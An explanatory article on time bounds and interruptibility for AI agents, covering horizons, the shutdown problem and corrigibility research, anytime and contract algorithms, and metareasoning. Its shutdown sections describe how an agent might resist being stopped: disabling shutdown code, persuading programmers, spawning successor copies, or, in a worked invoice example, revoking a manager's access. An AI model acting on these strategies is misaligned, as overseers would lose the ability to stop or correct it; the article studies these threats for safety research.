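# Time limits and interruptibility as safety constraints on AI agents

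## What does it mean to bound an agent in time, and what is that supposed to achieve?

An AI agent is a program that pursues an objective by repeatedly observing its surroundings and choosing an action. A chess engine is an agent in this sense, and so is a language model that a company has connected to its email and accounting software. Designers can bound an agent in time by limiting how long it thinks, how long it runs or how far into the future its objective reaches. They can also keep the ability to stop it at any moment. Some of these limits exist mainly to save computing time, but AI safety researchers study them in the hope that an agent with limits on its time is easier to oversee and shut down.

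The idea of controlling a capable machine by stopping it is about as old as computing. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a game-theoretic study by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned about machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere". The computer scientist Stuart Russell cites this warning in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016).

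### Reward, policy and planning horizon

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical scores. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action based on what it has observed so far. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. "Reward" here means only the number that the training or planning procedure tries to increase, and doesn't imply pleasure or payment.

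Rewards arrive at different times, so the designer has to decide how much the later ones count. The usual device is a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k times its face value, and the agent maximizes the expected value of the sum, known as the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In Murphy's example, the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is then worth 0.86 at the start, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent prefers the quicker route. With γ at 0, the agent is completely myopic and counts only the immediate reward. Setting γ to 1 makes all rewards count equally, which works when the run has a known last step.

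An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future its objective counts outcomes. This horizon can be a sharp cutoff. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a finite-horizon agent as one that does not care what happens after some step m. Discounting instead reduces the weight of later outcomes gradually, because γ^k shrinks without ever reaching zero. The thesis therefore defines an effective horizon, the number of steps that covers all but a small fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, this equals log ε / log γ, rounded up. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1%, the effective horizon is 459 steps, or a little under eight hours if each step takes a minute. The remaining 1% can still matter. A reward of 1,000 at step 500 is worth about 6.6 at the start, enough to outweigh several small rewards in the near term. An agent with a sharp horizon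 at step 459 would give that reward no weight.

Murphy notes that the discount factor γ also reflects an assumption that the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step, so 0.99 suits an agent expected to last about 100 steps. The arithmetic is the same whether distant rewards count for less because the designer chose so or because the agent may no longer be running when they arrive. People therefore easily mistake a limit on what the objective counts for a limit on how long the agent runs. A discount factor does not stop the agent, so one with a very low γ can run for years while choosing every action for the sake of the next few minutes.

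### Four separate limits

Suppose a company sets an agent to work overnight on its invoices. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order and a payment, corrects ledger entries, emails suppliers about discrepancies and leaves a list of open cases for the accounts clerk. The company can bound this agent in four ways, and each can apply without the other three.

A time bound can limit how much the agent thinks. A language model reasons by writing text, in word pieces called tokens, before it answers, and a thinking budget caps the number of tokens it may use. An agent with a budget of 2,000 tokens per invoice cannot reason at length about a hard case, but it can still run all week if invoices keep arriving. The budget also doesn't affect which outcomes count toward the agent's objective or whether anyone can halt the program.

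A deadline is a time, fixed in advance, by which the agent must stop. Suppose the company's scheduling software ends the process at six in the morning. Until then, the agent can spend three hours on a single puzzling invoice. Its objective may also extend past six. If the reward depends on how the accounts look at the end of the quarter, the agent's best use of its last ten minutes may be to schedule payments and emails to go out after it has stopped. The deadline also doesn't help a manager who notices at two that the agent is paying the wrong supplier.

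With a short planning horizon, the company changes the agent's objective but doesn't limit how long it runs. If the reward covers only what happens to the current invoice within ten minutes, the agent can still process invoices for a year without a time budget or a stop button. One side effect is that a guess that closes the case now scores well even if the supplier complains next week, because the complaint falls outside the ten minutes.

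Finally, the company can keep the power to interrupt the agent, which means that someone outside can stop or override it at a moment it did not choose. The mechanism is usually called a shutdown button, whatever form it takes. A company might have this button and no other time limit, so that the agent can reason at any length, plan for the whole quarter and work with no finishing time. The button does not guarantee that the ledger is in order when someone presses it. If the agent has debited one account but not yet credited the other, the books are wrong until somebody repairs them.

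Real designs often combine these limits. A shutdown timer, for instance, sets a deadline through the agent's objective, using a reward under which the best policy is to be shut down by a fixed time. Other designs keep a limit in place but undo its effect. If a company restarts its agent every evening with the notes from the night before, the limit applies to each run but may not bound the agent as a whole.

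### What the limits are for

People hope that bounding an agent will do more than make it stop on time. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an artificial general intelligence that carries out a series of human orders, each limited in scope and achievable with bounded effort and resources. The entry suggests that such a system might be easier to make safe than one that autonomously pursues long-term goals in the world, partly because it can ask its user questions before and during a task.

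*bounded ai might be viable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the more pessimistic premise that a pause in AI development and a technical solution that would make arbitrarily strong AI beneficial both look unlikely. It suggests that people might still get by if they could keep the impact of AI systems reliably bounded and interruptible, even when the systems scheme against the bounds.

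Both texts are about bounding effort or impact, for which time is only a proxy. An agent with payment rights can empty an account in under a second. A time limit reduces harm to the extent that the harm takes time to do, or that the limit gives people a chance to review the agent's work before it continues.

### The shutdown problem

Stopping a simple program is easy. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes why stopping a more general agent is harder: it could consider disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the button or building a new agent that has no button. The paper calls the property it seeks corrigibility, which requires at least four things. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such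 as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

This is the broad version of the shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues use the name "shutdown problem" for a narrower task within it, which is to find a utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) that makes an agent obey its shutdown button without trying to influence whether anyone presses it. The function must also favour building only successors that obey shutdown commands, and must otherwise leave the agent's normal goal in place. They found no function that met every requirement.

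Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduces the matter to three conditions. The agent must

1. shut down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

Thornley calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to, and "useful" if it meets the competence condition. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is shutdownable because it has no information that people could switch it off and no way to prevent them from doing so.

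The clause about *causing* a press is there because a designer can overcorrect. Soares and colleagues prove that if the score for being shut down is too low, an agent can gain by preventing the press, and that if the score is too high, it can gain by causing the press, perhaps by deliberately doing harm until the programmers press the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, nonetheless drops this clause, arguing that an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. He also replaces the button with any request to shut down, and ties the requirement to particular circumstances, since people may want different behaviour in different situations.

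Thornley's conditions are the easiest of these to check against what an agent does. But they omit a part of the broad version that matters a lot for agents that can start other programs. If the invoice agent launches a copy of itself at five and stops at six, the copy keeps working.

### Why an agent might resist being stopped

The best-known reason an agent might resist being shut down comes from Russell's 2019 book, which Thornley quotes: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In his Scientific American essay, Russell imagines a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. It has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. The argument requires an objective that the agent serves better by running than by stopping, and some available action that keeps it running. It doesn't require malice, a survival instinct, programmed self-preservation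 or even desires. Thornley notes that the agent only has to act as though it wants to achieve its goal and knows that people could shut it down.

The invoice agent can face the same choice. Its reward is the number of invoices it has matched by 6 p.m., and the manager tries to halt it at 2 p.m., when it has matched 400 of 1,000. Stopping forfeits up to 600 points. If the agent has the permissions to revoke the manager's access, and its objective contains no term for that access, revoking it has a higher expected score than stopping.

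The argument proves less than its fame suggests. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, so it may not pursue survival on balance just because survival is useful for one of them. *The Off-Switch Game* formally models a robot that has an incentive to leave its off switch working. The robot is uncertain how much its plan is worth to a human, and it treats the human's decision to press the switch as evidence that the plan is bad. The incentive holds as long as the human is not too irrational.

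Time limits target a different premise, that the agent's objective counts something that would happen after the stop. An agent with nothing to gain from running for another hour would seem to have no reason to resist being stopped. Whether the formal results support this depends on how the designer imposes the limit.

### Four tests for a time limit

An agent with a deadline must stop by a fixed time, and an interruptible agent must stop when its operator tells it to. In both cases, any processes it has started must stop too, and it must not have acted beforehand to avoid being stopped. It also matters who gives the order. *The Off-Switch Game* argues that a self-driving car should not give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

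**Does it leave a usable result and a safe state?** An agent can leave one without the other. If the manager stops the invoice agent at two, it can leave a clean list of 400 matched invoices, which is usable, along with a correction posted to only one of two accounts, which is unsafe.

**Can a person check its work?** The clerk needs a record of what the agent changed and why, short enough for one person to read. One night's changes might take a morning to read, but nobody would read three months' worth.

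**How much ability is lost?** Thorstad uses the term "safety tax" for the performance lost to a safety measure. Some of the loss is easy to count, such as the invoices still unmatched at six, but some is harder to see. An agent might get through the night's work faster if it spent the first hour building a table of supplier names, but it has reason to do so only if it plans more than an hour ahead.

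If making an agent shutdownable also makes it less useful, that affects safety as well as profit. Thornley points out that if the only shutdownable agents are not useful, developers may choose useful agents that are not shutdownable. Researchers disagree about how much usefulness it is acceptable to lose. Soares and colleagues consider a failure to produce corrigible agents sufficient reason to give up on a project, which rules out accepting a less obedient agent because it is more capable. Thorstad would first establish where resistance to shutdown comes from and how widespread it is, and then ask whether preventing it justifies the loss of usefulness.

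## How can an algorithm have a usable answer whenever it is stopped?

An ordinary algorithm returns its answer only when it finishes, so stopping it early usually yields nothing. In the late 1980s, AI researchers began to design algorithms that still give a usable answer when stopped early, because robots and medical systems often have to act before an exact calculation can finish. The researchers' methods also help with one of the tests for a time limit, which is whether an interrupted agent leaves a usable result.

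Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. One of their examples is a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and somebody behind it puts down objects at irregular intervals. The robot must classify each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available varies with the speed of the belt and the number of objects on it. A program that always takes four seconds would not finish if the robot had only three, and would not use the extra time if it had ten.

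The robot needs a program that can pause and resume with almost no overhead, returns some answer whenever it is stopped, and gives answers that improve with time in a well-behaved way. Dean and Boddy consider the last two characteristics the distinctive ones, and many familiar methods have both. For example, a chess program can look one move ahead, then two, then three, and when stopped, play the best move from the deepest search it has completed.

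A year earlier, Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, had criticized the habit of treating an unfinished computation as worthless. A partly sorted file, for instance, can still be useful. He listed several properties that a method should have when time is short:

- **Continuity:** a slightly shorter running time causes only a slight loss of value.
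- **Monotonicity:** more computation never makes the result worse.
- **Convergence:** with enough time, the method reaches the best possible result.

Horvitz notes that methods with continuity and monotonicity usually take longer to reach the complete solution, because producing useful partial results takes extra work.

Monotonicity is easy to arrange if the program can compare its answers, because it can keep the best one so far. A route planner can compare the lengths of two routes, but there is no such simple measure for legal opinions or for much of what language models write. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) describes three measures of quality that have proved useful: the probability that the answer is correct, its distance from the exact answer, and its level of detail.

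### Performance profiles

A performance profile is the curve that gives the expected quality of the answer for each amount of computing time. Dean and Boddy compare several shapes. An ordinary algorithm has a step-shaped profile, with zero quality until it finishes and full quality afterwards. Other profiles rise in a straight line, with or without a ceiling. The most useful shape for their purposes has diminishing returns, which means that each further second adds no more than the one before. A simple example is

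Q(t) = 1 − e^(−t),

where t is the time in minutes and 1 is perfect quality. The quality is 0.63 after one minute, 0.86 after two and 0.95 after three.

Diminishing returns make it easy to divide time between several tasks. If five objects are on the belt, the robot can give each small slice of time to the object whose profile is rising fastest, among those it can still act on. Dean and Boddy's scheduling procedure applies this rule while working backwards from the last predicted event, and gets arbitrarily close to the optimum as the slices shrink. The rule fails for step-shaped profiles, because a slice that adds nothing now may be necessary for a large gain later.

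To measure a profile, a designer can run the algorithm on a sample of typical problems, record the quality at a series of times, and average the results. Quality on a new problem may be far from the average, so Zilberstein also uses profiles that give the probability distribution of quality for each running time.

The quality of an answer also depends on the quality of the input, so a conditional performance profile has a separate curve for each level of input quality. Zilberstein describes a simulated robot in which a vision program maps the surroundings and a planning program finds a route across the map. The planner makes a coarse plan and then refines it one segment at a time, and its profile has one curve for each level of map accuracy. It found routes about 10% longer than the shortest route in about 30% of the time that a standard search needed to finish. A profile measured on one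 kind of map may not hold for another.

A better answer can be less useful if it arrives late, since the object may have left the belt by the time the robot has classified it. Metareasoning weighs the expected improvement in the answer against the value lost by waiting. The performance profile gives only the expected improvement.

### Interruptible and contract algorithms

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein divided anytime algorithms into two kinds. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far. A contract algorithm must receive its running time before it starts, and may have nothing useful until that time is up. Both kinds trade time for quality, and a performance profile describes that tradeoff. For a contract algorithm, the profile gives the quality after t minutes only if the algorithm was set at the start to run for t minutes.

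The invoice agent could work either way. An interruptible version matches one invoice at a time and adds each match to a list, so if the manager stops it at 2 a.m., the list contains the matches made so far. A contract version learns at 10 p.m. that it has eight hours. It spends the first hours building a table of supplier names, then compares all the invoices at once and writes the list in the last half hour. Its list may be better at 6 a.m., but if the manager stops it at 2 a.m., it has produced only the table of names.

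A contract algorithm is therefore enough for a deadline, while an interruption calls for an interruptible algorithm. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, note that contract algorithms are often more intuitive to design, with simpler data and control structures. But they also note that a contract algorithm may be unable to use the extra time if its deadline moves later.

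### The doubling schedule

Russell and Zilberstein found a way to turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The system runs the contract algorithm with a time limit of 1 unit, then restarts it with time limits of 2, 4, 8 units and so on. It keeps the answer from the last run that finished and returns that answer when interrupted.

The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract ends, because the system has used the time but does not yet have the answer. If the contract of length 8 is about to end, the system has run for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and its best finished answer comes from the contract of length 4. If the interruption time had been set in advance, the system could have run a single contract of 15 units, 3.75 times as long as the one that produced its answer.

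| Contract in progress | Time at which it ends | Longest finished contract just before the end | Time spent divided by that length | The same ratio just after the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 | 1.875 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 | 1.94 |
| 2^k | 2^(k+1) − 1 | 2^(k−1) | 4 − 1/2^(k−1) | 2 − 1/2^k |

Bernstein and colleagues define a schedule's acceleration ratio as the smallest r such that interrupting it at any time t gives an answer at least as good as a single contract of length t/r would. For the doubling schedule, r is 4, because the worst-case ratio of t to the length of the longest finished contract rises towards 4 but never reaches it. A processor four times as fast would therefore make up for not knowing when the interruption will come.

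The factor of four applies to time, and the loss in quality depends on the profile. With the profile 1 − e^(−t), with t in minutes, an interruption after 12 minutes gives at worst the answer from a 3-minute contract, which has quality 0.95 instead of almost exactly 1. An interruption after 2 minutes can give an answer of quality 0.39 instead of 0.86. With a step-shaped profile, a quarter of the time may produce nothing.

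The guarantee also begins only when the first contract has finished, because no schedule can guarantee an answer if it is interrupted immediately. The theory therefore assumes either that the first contract has ended or that the sequence begins with arbitrarily short contracts. In practice, a designer can make the first contract very short, provided the algorithm can do something useful in that time.

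### Why four is the best possible

A designer might hope to do better by making the contracts grow at a different rate. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, give the acceleration ratio when each contract is a times as long as the one before:

r = a² / (a − 1).

At a = 2 this is 4. It rises to 4.5 if the contracts grow by a factor of 1.5, because the system spends too much time on short contracts that later ones replace. It is also 4.5 if they grow by a factor of 3, because the system waits too long for the next answer.

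Irregular schedules don't help either. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) proves that no sequence of contracts on one processor has a ratio below 4. Bernstein and colleagues later proved a more general result, and their argument shortens to a few lines for one processor.

Let S_k be the total time spent when contract k ends. The length of contract k is then S_k − S_(k−1). Just before contract k + 1 ends, contract k is the longest that has finished, so a schedule with acceleration ratio r must satisfy

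S_(k+1) ≤ r (S_k − S_(k−1)).

Now let g_k = S_(k+1) / S_k, the factor by which the total time grows from one contract's end to the next. Dividing the inequality by S_k gives g_k ≤ r (1 − 1/g_(k−1)). Dividing again by g_(k−1), and writing u for 1/g_(k−1), gives

g_k / g_(k−1) ≤ r · u(1 − u).

The product u(1 − u) is at most 1/4, so each growth factor is at most r/4 times the one before. If r is less than 4, the growth factors shrink by at least a fixed proportion each time and eventually fall below 1. The total time spent would then decrease, which is impossible. If r is 3.9 and the total at first doubles, the growth factor would fall below 1 within 28 contracts.

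The product reaches 1/4 only when u is 1/2, so the total time doubles. This suggests why doubling is special. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that in an idealized setting without a first contract, every schedule that achieves 4 is a doubling schedule. These schedules differ only in a common factor that scales all the contracts.

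The proof assumes that each contract starts from scratch. Bernstein and colleagues mention that some algorithms can save information from one run and use it to speed up the next. These algorithms may lose less than the theory predicts.

### More processors and more problems

With several processors, contracts can run side by side. Bernstein and colleagues assign contracts to m processors in turn, making each contract (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the previous one. They prove that this schedule is optimal, with an acceleration ratio of

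(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m.

The ratio is 4 for one processor, 2.60 for two, 2.12 for three and 1.40 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of processors grows. Each processor then spends nearly all its time on its latest contract, and some processor is always close to finishing one. The improvement comes from extra hardware, so it reduces the delay but not the total amount of computing.

The best possible acceleration ratio gets worse when one processor works on several problems and the person who interrupts it can ask for the answer to any one of them, without saying beforehand which. For n problems, the ratio is n((n + 1)/n)^(n+1), which is 6.75 for two problems and 28.5 for ten. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2006), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problems*, proved the optimal ratio for any number of problems and processors, settling a conjecture that had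 been open since 2003.

The ratio of 28.5 compares the system with an ideal algorithm that is given the question in advance and spends no time on the other nine. Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz (2018), in *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving*, argue that this comparison is unfair when the user wants all the answers. For example, a medical system may have to report on every condition it assesses. If the ideal algorithm must instead divide its time equally among the problems, the ratio for ten problems on one processor falls to 2.85.

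Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz prefer a measure they call deficiency. It is how many times longer all the finished contracts could have been if the scheduler had known the interruption time, when the shortest is compared with the shortest and so on up to the longest. They construct a schedule whose deficiency is at most 4, however many problems there are. For an agent that works on a long list of cases, this bound is more reassuring than the acceleration ratio.

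### Soft deadlines and predicted interruptions

The worst case is an interruption that comes shortly before the end of a contract and takes effect immediately. Angelopoulos and Kamali describe a variant with a grace period, in which the system may finish its current contract after the interruption, so a stop at that point wastes much less work. If the agent is doing damage, however, the grace period also gives it more time to continue.

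Forecasting when the interruption will come can also help. Suppose the manager will probably ask for the invoice list after 480 minutes. The system can stretch its doubling schedule so that a contract of 240 minutes ends exactly then. If the forecast is right, the acceleration ratio is 2, and even if it is badly wrong, the ratio is no worse than 4. No schedule that keeps the guarantee of 4 can do better than 2 when the forecast is right.

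A small forecast error can nearly double this schedule's ratio. If the manager arrives one minute early, at 479 minutes, the long contract has not finished, so the best answer comes from a 120-minute contract and the ratio is 3.99 instead of 2. Angelopoulos and Kamali suggest leaving a margin. If the long contract ends 10% early, at 432 minutes, it is 216 minutes long, and the ratio at 480 minutes is 2.22. This is slightly worse than 2, but the long contract's answer is ready even if the manager comes up to 48 minutes early.

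Angelopoulos and colleagues replace the single forecast with a probability distribution over interruption times. They judge a schedule by the expected interruption time divided by the expected length of the longest finished contract. For any distribution, some doubling schedule brings this ratio arbitrarily close to 4 ln 2 (about 2.77), and for the least favourable distributions, no schedule with the guarantee of 4 achieves a lower ratio. They also show, for one of these least favourable distributions, that performance declines smoothly as the forecast becomes less accurate.

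More recent work is about how to choose among schedules that all achieve the ratio of 4. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) shows how to find the schedule that is best by a standard the designer sets, either how much forecast errors of different sizes matter or how much risk is acceptable.

These results mean that an algorithm can be designed for an expected deadline and still handle an earlier interruption. For example, a company that usually stops its agent at six but sometimes earlier can plan for six and still be guaranteed an answer if it stops the agent at two.

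### Systems made of anytime parts

Most useful systems consist of several programs, each of which uses the output of another. Dean and Boddy left open how to calculate the performance profile of such a system from the profiles of its parts. Russell and Zilberstein took up this problem in 1991, and Zilberstein gives a worked example.

An automated repair system first diagnoses a fault and then treats it. Both steps are anytime algorithms, with profiles 1 − e^(−λ₁t) for diagnosis and 1 − e^(−λ₂t) for treatment. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ determine how fast each one improves. The system has a total time t, of which it spends x on diagnosis and t − x on treatment. If the quality of the whole is the sum of the two qualities, the designer has to choose x to maximize

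Q(x) = (1 − e^(−λ₁x)) + (1 − e^(−λ₂(t−x))).

At the best value of x, another second of diagnosis would add exactly as much as another second of treatment. Setting the two rates of improvement equal gives

x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

When time is short, the system should spend most of it on the step that improves faster. Suppose diagnosis improves twice as fast as treatment, with λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1 per minute. If the system has three minutes, it should spend 1.23 minutes, or 41%, on diagnosis. If it has only half a minute, it should spend 0.40 minutes, or about 80%, on diagnosis.

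The right split therefore depends on the total time, so a system can lose interruptibility even if every part is interruptible. Suppose the system is scheduled to run for three minutes and someone stops it after one. It is still working on the diagnosis, so it can return its best diagnosis so far but no treatment. The system as a whole is a contract algorithm, but the designer can restore interruptibility with the doubling schedule, in which the system produces a quick diagnosis and treatment, then increasingly careful pairs.

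Adding the two qualities is a simplification, because treating the wrong fault may be worth nothing. A conditional performance profile describes this dependence better, because it gives the treatment step a separate curve for each quality of diagnosis.

When a program has many parts, dividing time among them is harder. Zilberstein reports that the general problem is NP-complete, which suggests that exact solutions may be practical only for small programs. An efficient method exists if no result feeds into more than one later step, better inputs always lead to better outputs, and no part has more than a fixed number of inputs. The designer can then combine a few neighbouring parts at a time, and the planning work grows only in proportion to the size of the program. If two later steps share a result, their time allocations are no longer independent. Zilberstein and his colleagues developed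 approximate methods for such cases.

The plan can also change during the run. If the diagnosis turns out better or worse than expected, the system can reallocate the remaining time among the steps that are left.

Zilberstein reports one test of the whole approach, on a program that locates defective components in a machine. A student, A. Pos, built it from two anytime parts, first as a contract algorithm and then in an interruptible version. The interruptible version was slower by a factor of about 2, while the theoretical worst case is 4. This is a single program, but the doubling schedule also produces a factor between 2 and 4 at most moments, and the factor comes close to 4 only if the program is stopped just before a contract ends.

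### What the guarantee leaves out

The theory covers programs whose only product is an answer. Zilberstein assumes in his analysis of composite systems that the parts have no side effects, meaning that they change nothing outside themselves. The doubling schedule needs a similar assumption because it repeats the whole job with a larger time allowance each time. Repeating a route calculation is harmless, but an invoice agent run this way might email every supplier four or five times. The designer would have to let the agent plan repeatedly and act only once, and stopping it halfway through the action is a separate problem.

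The theory also treats the interruption as something that simply happens at a certain time. Zilberstein lists three reasons for stopping a program: nobody needs the result any more, a more urgent computation has to run, or the answer is already good enough. The program has no means of preventing the stop in any of these cases; a chess search, for example, has no access to the game clock.

An agent whose objective is the quality of its final answer benefits from more time until its performance profile levels off. If it can influence its own shutdown, it may therefore have a reason to resist. An interruptible design weakens that reason but does not remove it. If the manager stops the invoice agent at two, the contract version loses the entire list, while the interruptible version loses only the matches it would have made between two and six. The people in charge also lose less, so they may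 be quicker to stop it. But the remaining matches can still be enough reason for the agent to revoke the manager's access.

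## How should an agent decide when to stop thinking?

An interruptible algorithm has an answer ready at any moment, but if nobody else sets a stopping time, the agent has to choose one itself. It can do this by metareasoning, which means reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop computing and act.

The idea comes from decision theory, where Ronald Howard set out a way in 1966 to value information by how much it improves a decision. Matheson applied this to computation in 1968, and I. J. Good independently proposed it for chess programs the same year (Hay, Russell and colleagues, *Selecting Computations*, 2012). Good later defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995). Type I rationality is the classical ideal of always taking the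 best action, regardless of how long it takes to find. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that would choose the right move but might take 10^50 times too long.

### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a general method in *Principles of Metareasoning* and in a book, *Do the Right Thing*, both from 1991. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarizes the relevant chapter of the book. The value of a computation S is

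V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|).

Here α is the action the agent would take if it stopped thinking now, and α_S is the action it would take after computation S. U is the utility of an action, so the difference between the first two terms is the benefit of the computation. TC converts the computation's length, |S|, into lost utility. The agent can't know beforehand what S will reveal, so it uses the expected benefit, averaged over the possible results.

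Suppose the invoice agent estimates a 90% chance that an invoice is genuine and a 10% chance that it is a duplicate. Paying a genuine invoice scores 1, paying a duplicate scores −4, and holding the invoice for the clerk scores 0. Paying now has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A search of the payment records would show whether the invoice is genuine, and the agent would then pay only if it was, for an expected score of 0.9. The search therefore raises the expected score by 0.4, before accounting for time. If each minute spent searching lowers the score by 0.02, a five-minute search lowers it by 0.1 and is worth running. A 25-minute search lowers it by 0.5, so the agent should pay without searching.

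A computation that can't change the agent's action has no benefit. For example, if the agent would hold an invoice whatever a search found, even a one-second search wastes time.

In *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, the formula's subtraction is also limited to cases where the utility of the action and the cost of the computation can be separated and added. A supplier's discount that expires at noon breaks this condition, because the cost of a delay depends on whether the agent ends up paying.

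### A worked stopping point

Suppose an agent's answer has quality 1 − e^(−t/10) after t minutes, and each minute costs 0.02. The net value of stopping at time t is

N(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10) − 0.02t.

The agent should continue as long as quality rises faster than the cost. Quality rises at a rate of 0.1e^(−t/10) per minute, so the best stopping point satisfies

0.1e^(−t/10) = 0.02, which gives t = 10 ln 5, or about 16 minutes.

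The quality is then 0.8 and the time penalty is 0.32, leaving a net value of 0.48. Another seven minutes would raise the quality by 0.1, to 0.9, but would add 0.14 to the penalty.

If the penalty per minute of thinking doubles to 0.04, the stopping point moves to 10 ln 2.5, or about 9 minutes, and the quality falls to 0.6. With this profile, each doubling of the penalty cuts thinking time by about 7 minutes until it reaches zero.

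| Price per minute | Stopping time (minutes) | Quality | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |
| 0.01 | 23.0 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.04 | 9.2 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the same amount of utility for each second of thinking is an approximation. Russell and Subramanian compare it to keeping a taxi waiting, and note that no real loss can grow at a constant rate forever.

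An agent can also use what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, thinking until its answer reaches a preset standard. A standard of 0.8 would stop the agent at the same point here as a time penalty of 0.02. But on a harder problem where quality levels off at 0.7, the satisficing agent would never stop, while the agent with the time penalty would stop once quality was rising too slowly to offset the penalty.

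### Looking only one step ahead

The agent in this example knows its performance profile exactly. More often, an agent has to estimate the value of each computation, and the estimate should account for computations that might follow. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's full definition of this value as the expected improvement from performing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus the penalty for the whole sequence. The agent acts when no computation has a positive value.

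Calculating the exact value of further thinking can be harder than solving the original problem. Russell and Wefald therefore used a one-step approximation, which evaluates each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they tested it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method that judged positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. The paper also shows that the one-step assumption does not hold in general.

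The approximation can make an agent stop too early because it may take several computations to change a decision. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent must choose between two actions. One succeeds half the time. The other has a success rate that is equally likely to be one third or two thirds, and the agent can simulate it before choosing. Suppose each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.005.

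The first simulation is worthwhile. If it succeeds, the estimated success rate of the uncertain action rises from 1/2 to 5/9, and the agent would choose that action. If it fails, the estimate drops to 4/9, and the agent would choose the known action.

After an initial failure, however, one more success would only bring the estimate back to 1/2, equal to the known action's value. No single simulation can then improve the decision, so an agent following the one-step rule stops. It also stops after an initial success, because one failure would only produce a tie. It therefore always runs one simulation, for a net value of 0.523. If it instead continued until successes and failures differed by two, it would run 3.6 simulations on average and get a net value of 0.532.

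Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it calls for another computation, the optimal policy does too. They also tested a "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further simulations but only of one action at a time. On a problem with 25 possible actions, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule.

One Go-playing program stops simulating when an upper bound on the value of another simulation falls below a threshold, and saves the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with a nominal 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a standard search method. Some of this advantage came from choosing better simulations, so the win rate does not measure the benefit of stopping alone.

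A penalty for each computation also limits how long an optimal agent thinks on average. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. In the example with two actions, knowing the true success rate would raise the expected score from 0.5 to 0.583, so the average can't exceed about 17 simulations. A single run has no such limit, because successes and failures can keep cancelling each other out. A designer who needs a guaranteed maximum must also set a budget or a deadline.

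### When to check progress

A particular run may go better or worse than its performance profile predicts, so the agent can check its answer partway through and adjust its plan, but checking also takes time. Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein address both the variation between runs and the time spent checking in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001).

Hansen and Zilberstein's solution is a monitoring policy, a rule that gives, for every combination of elapsed time and answer quality, how much longer to run and whether to then check again or act without checking. They calculate the policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the latest possible time. Unlike the one-step rule, it therefore takes later choices into account in each choice.

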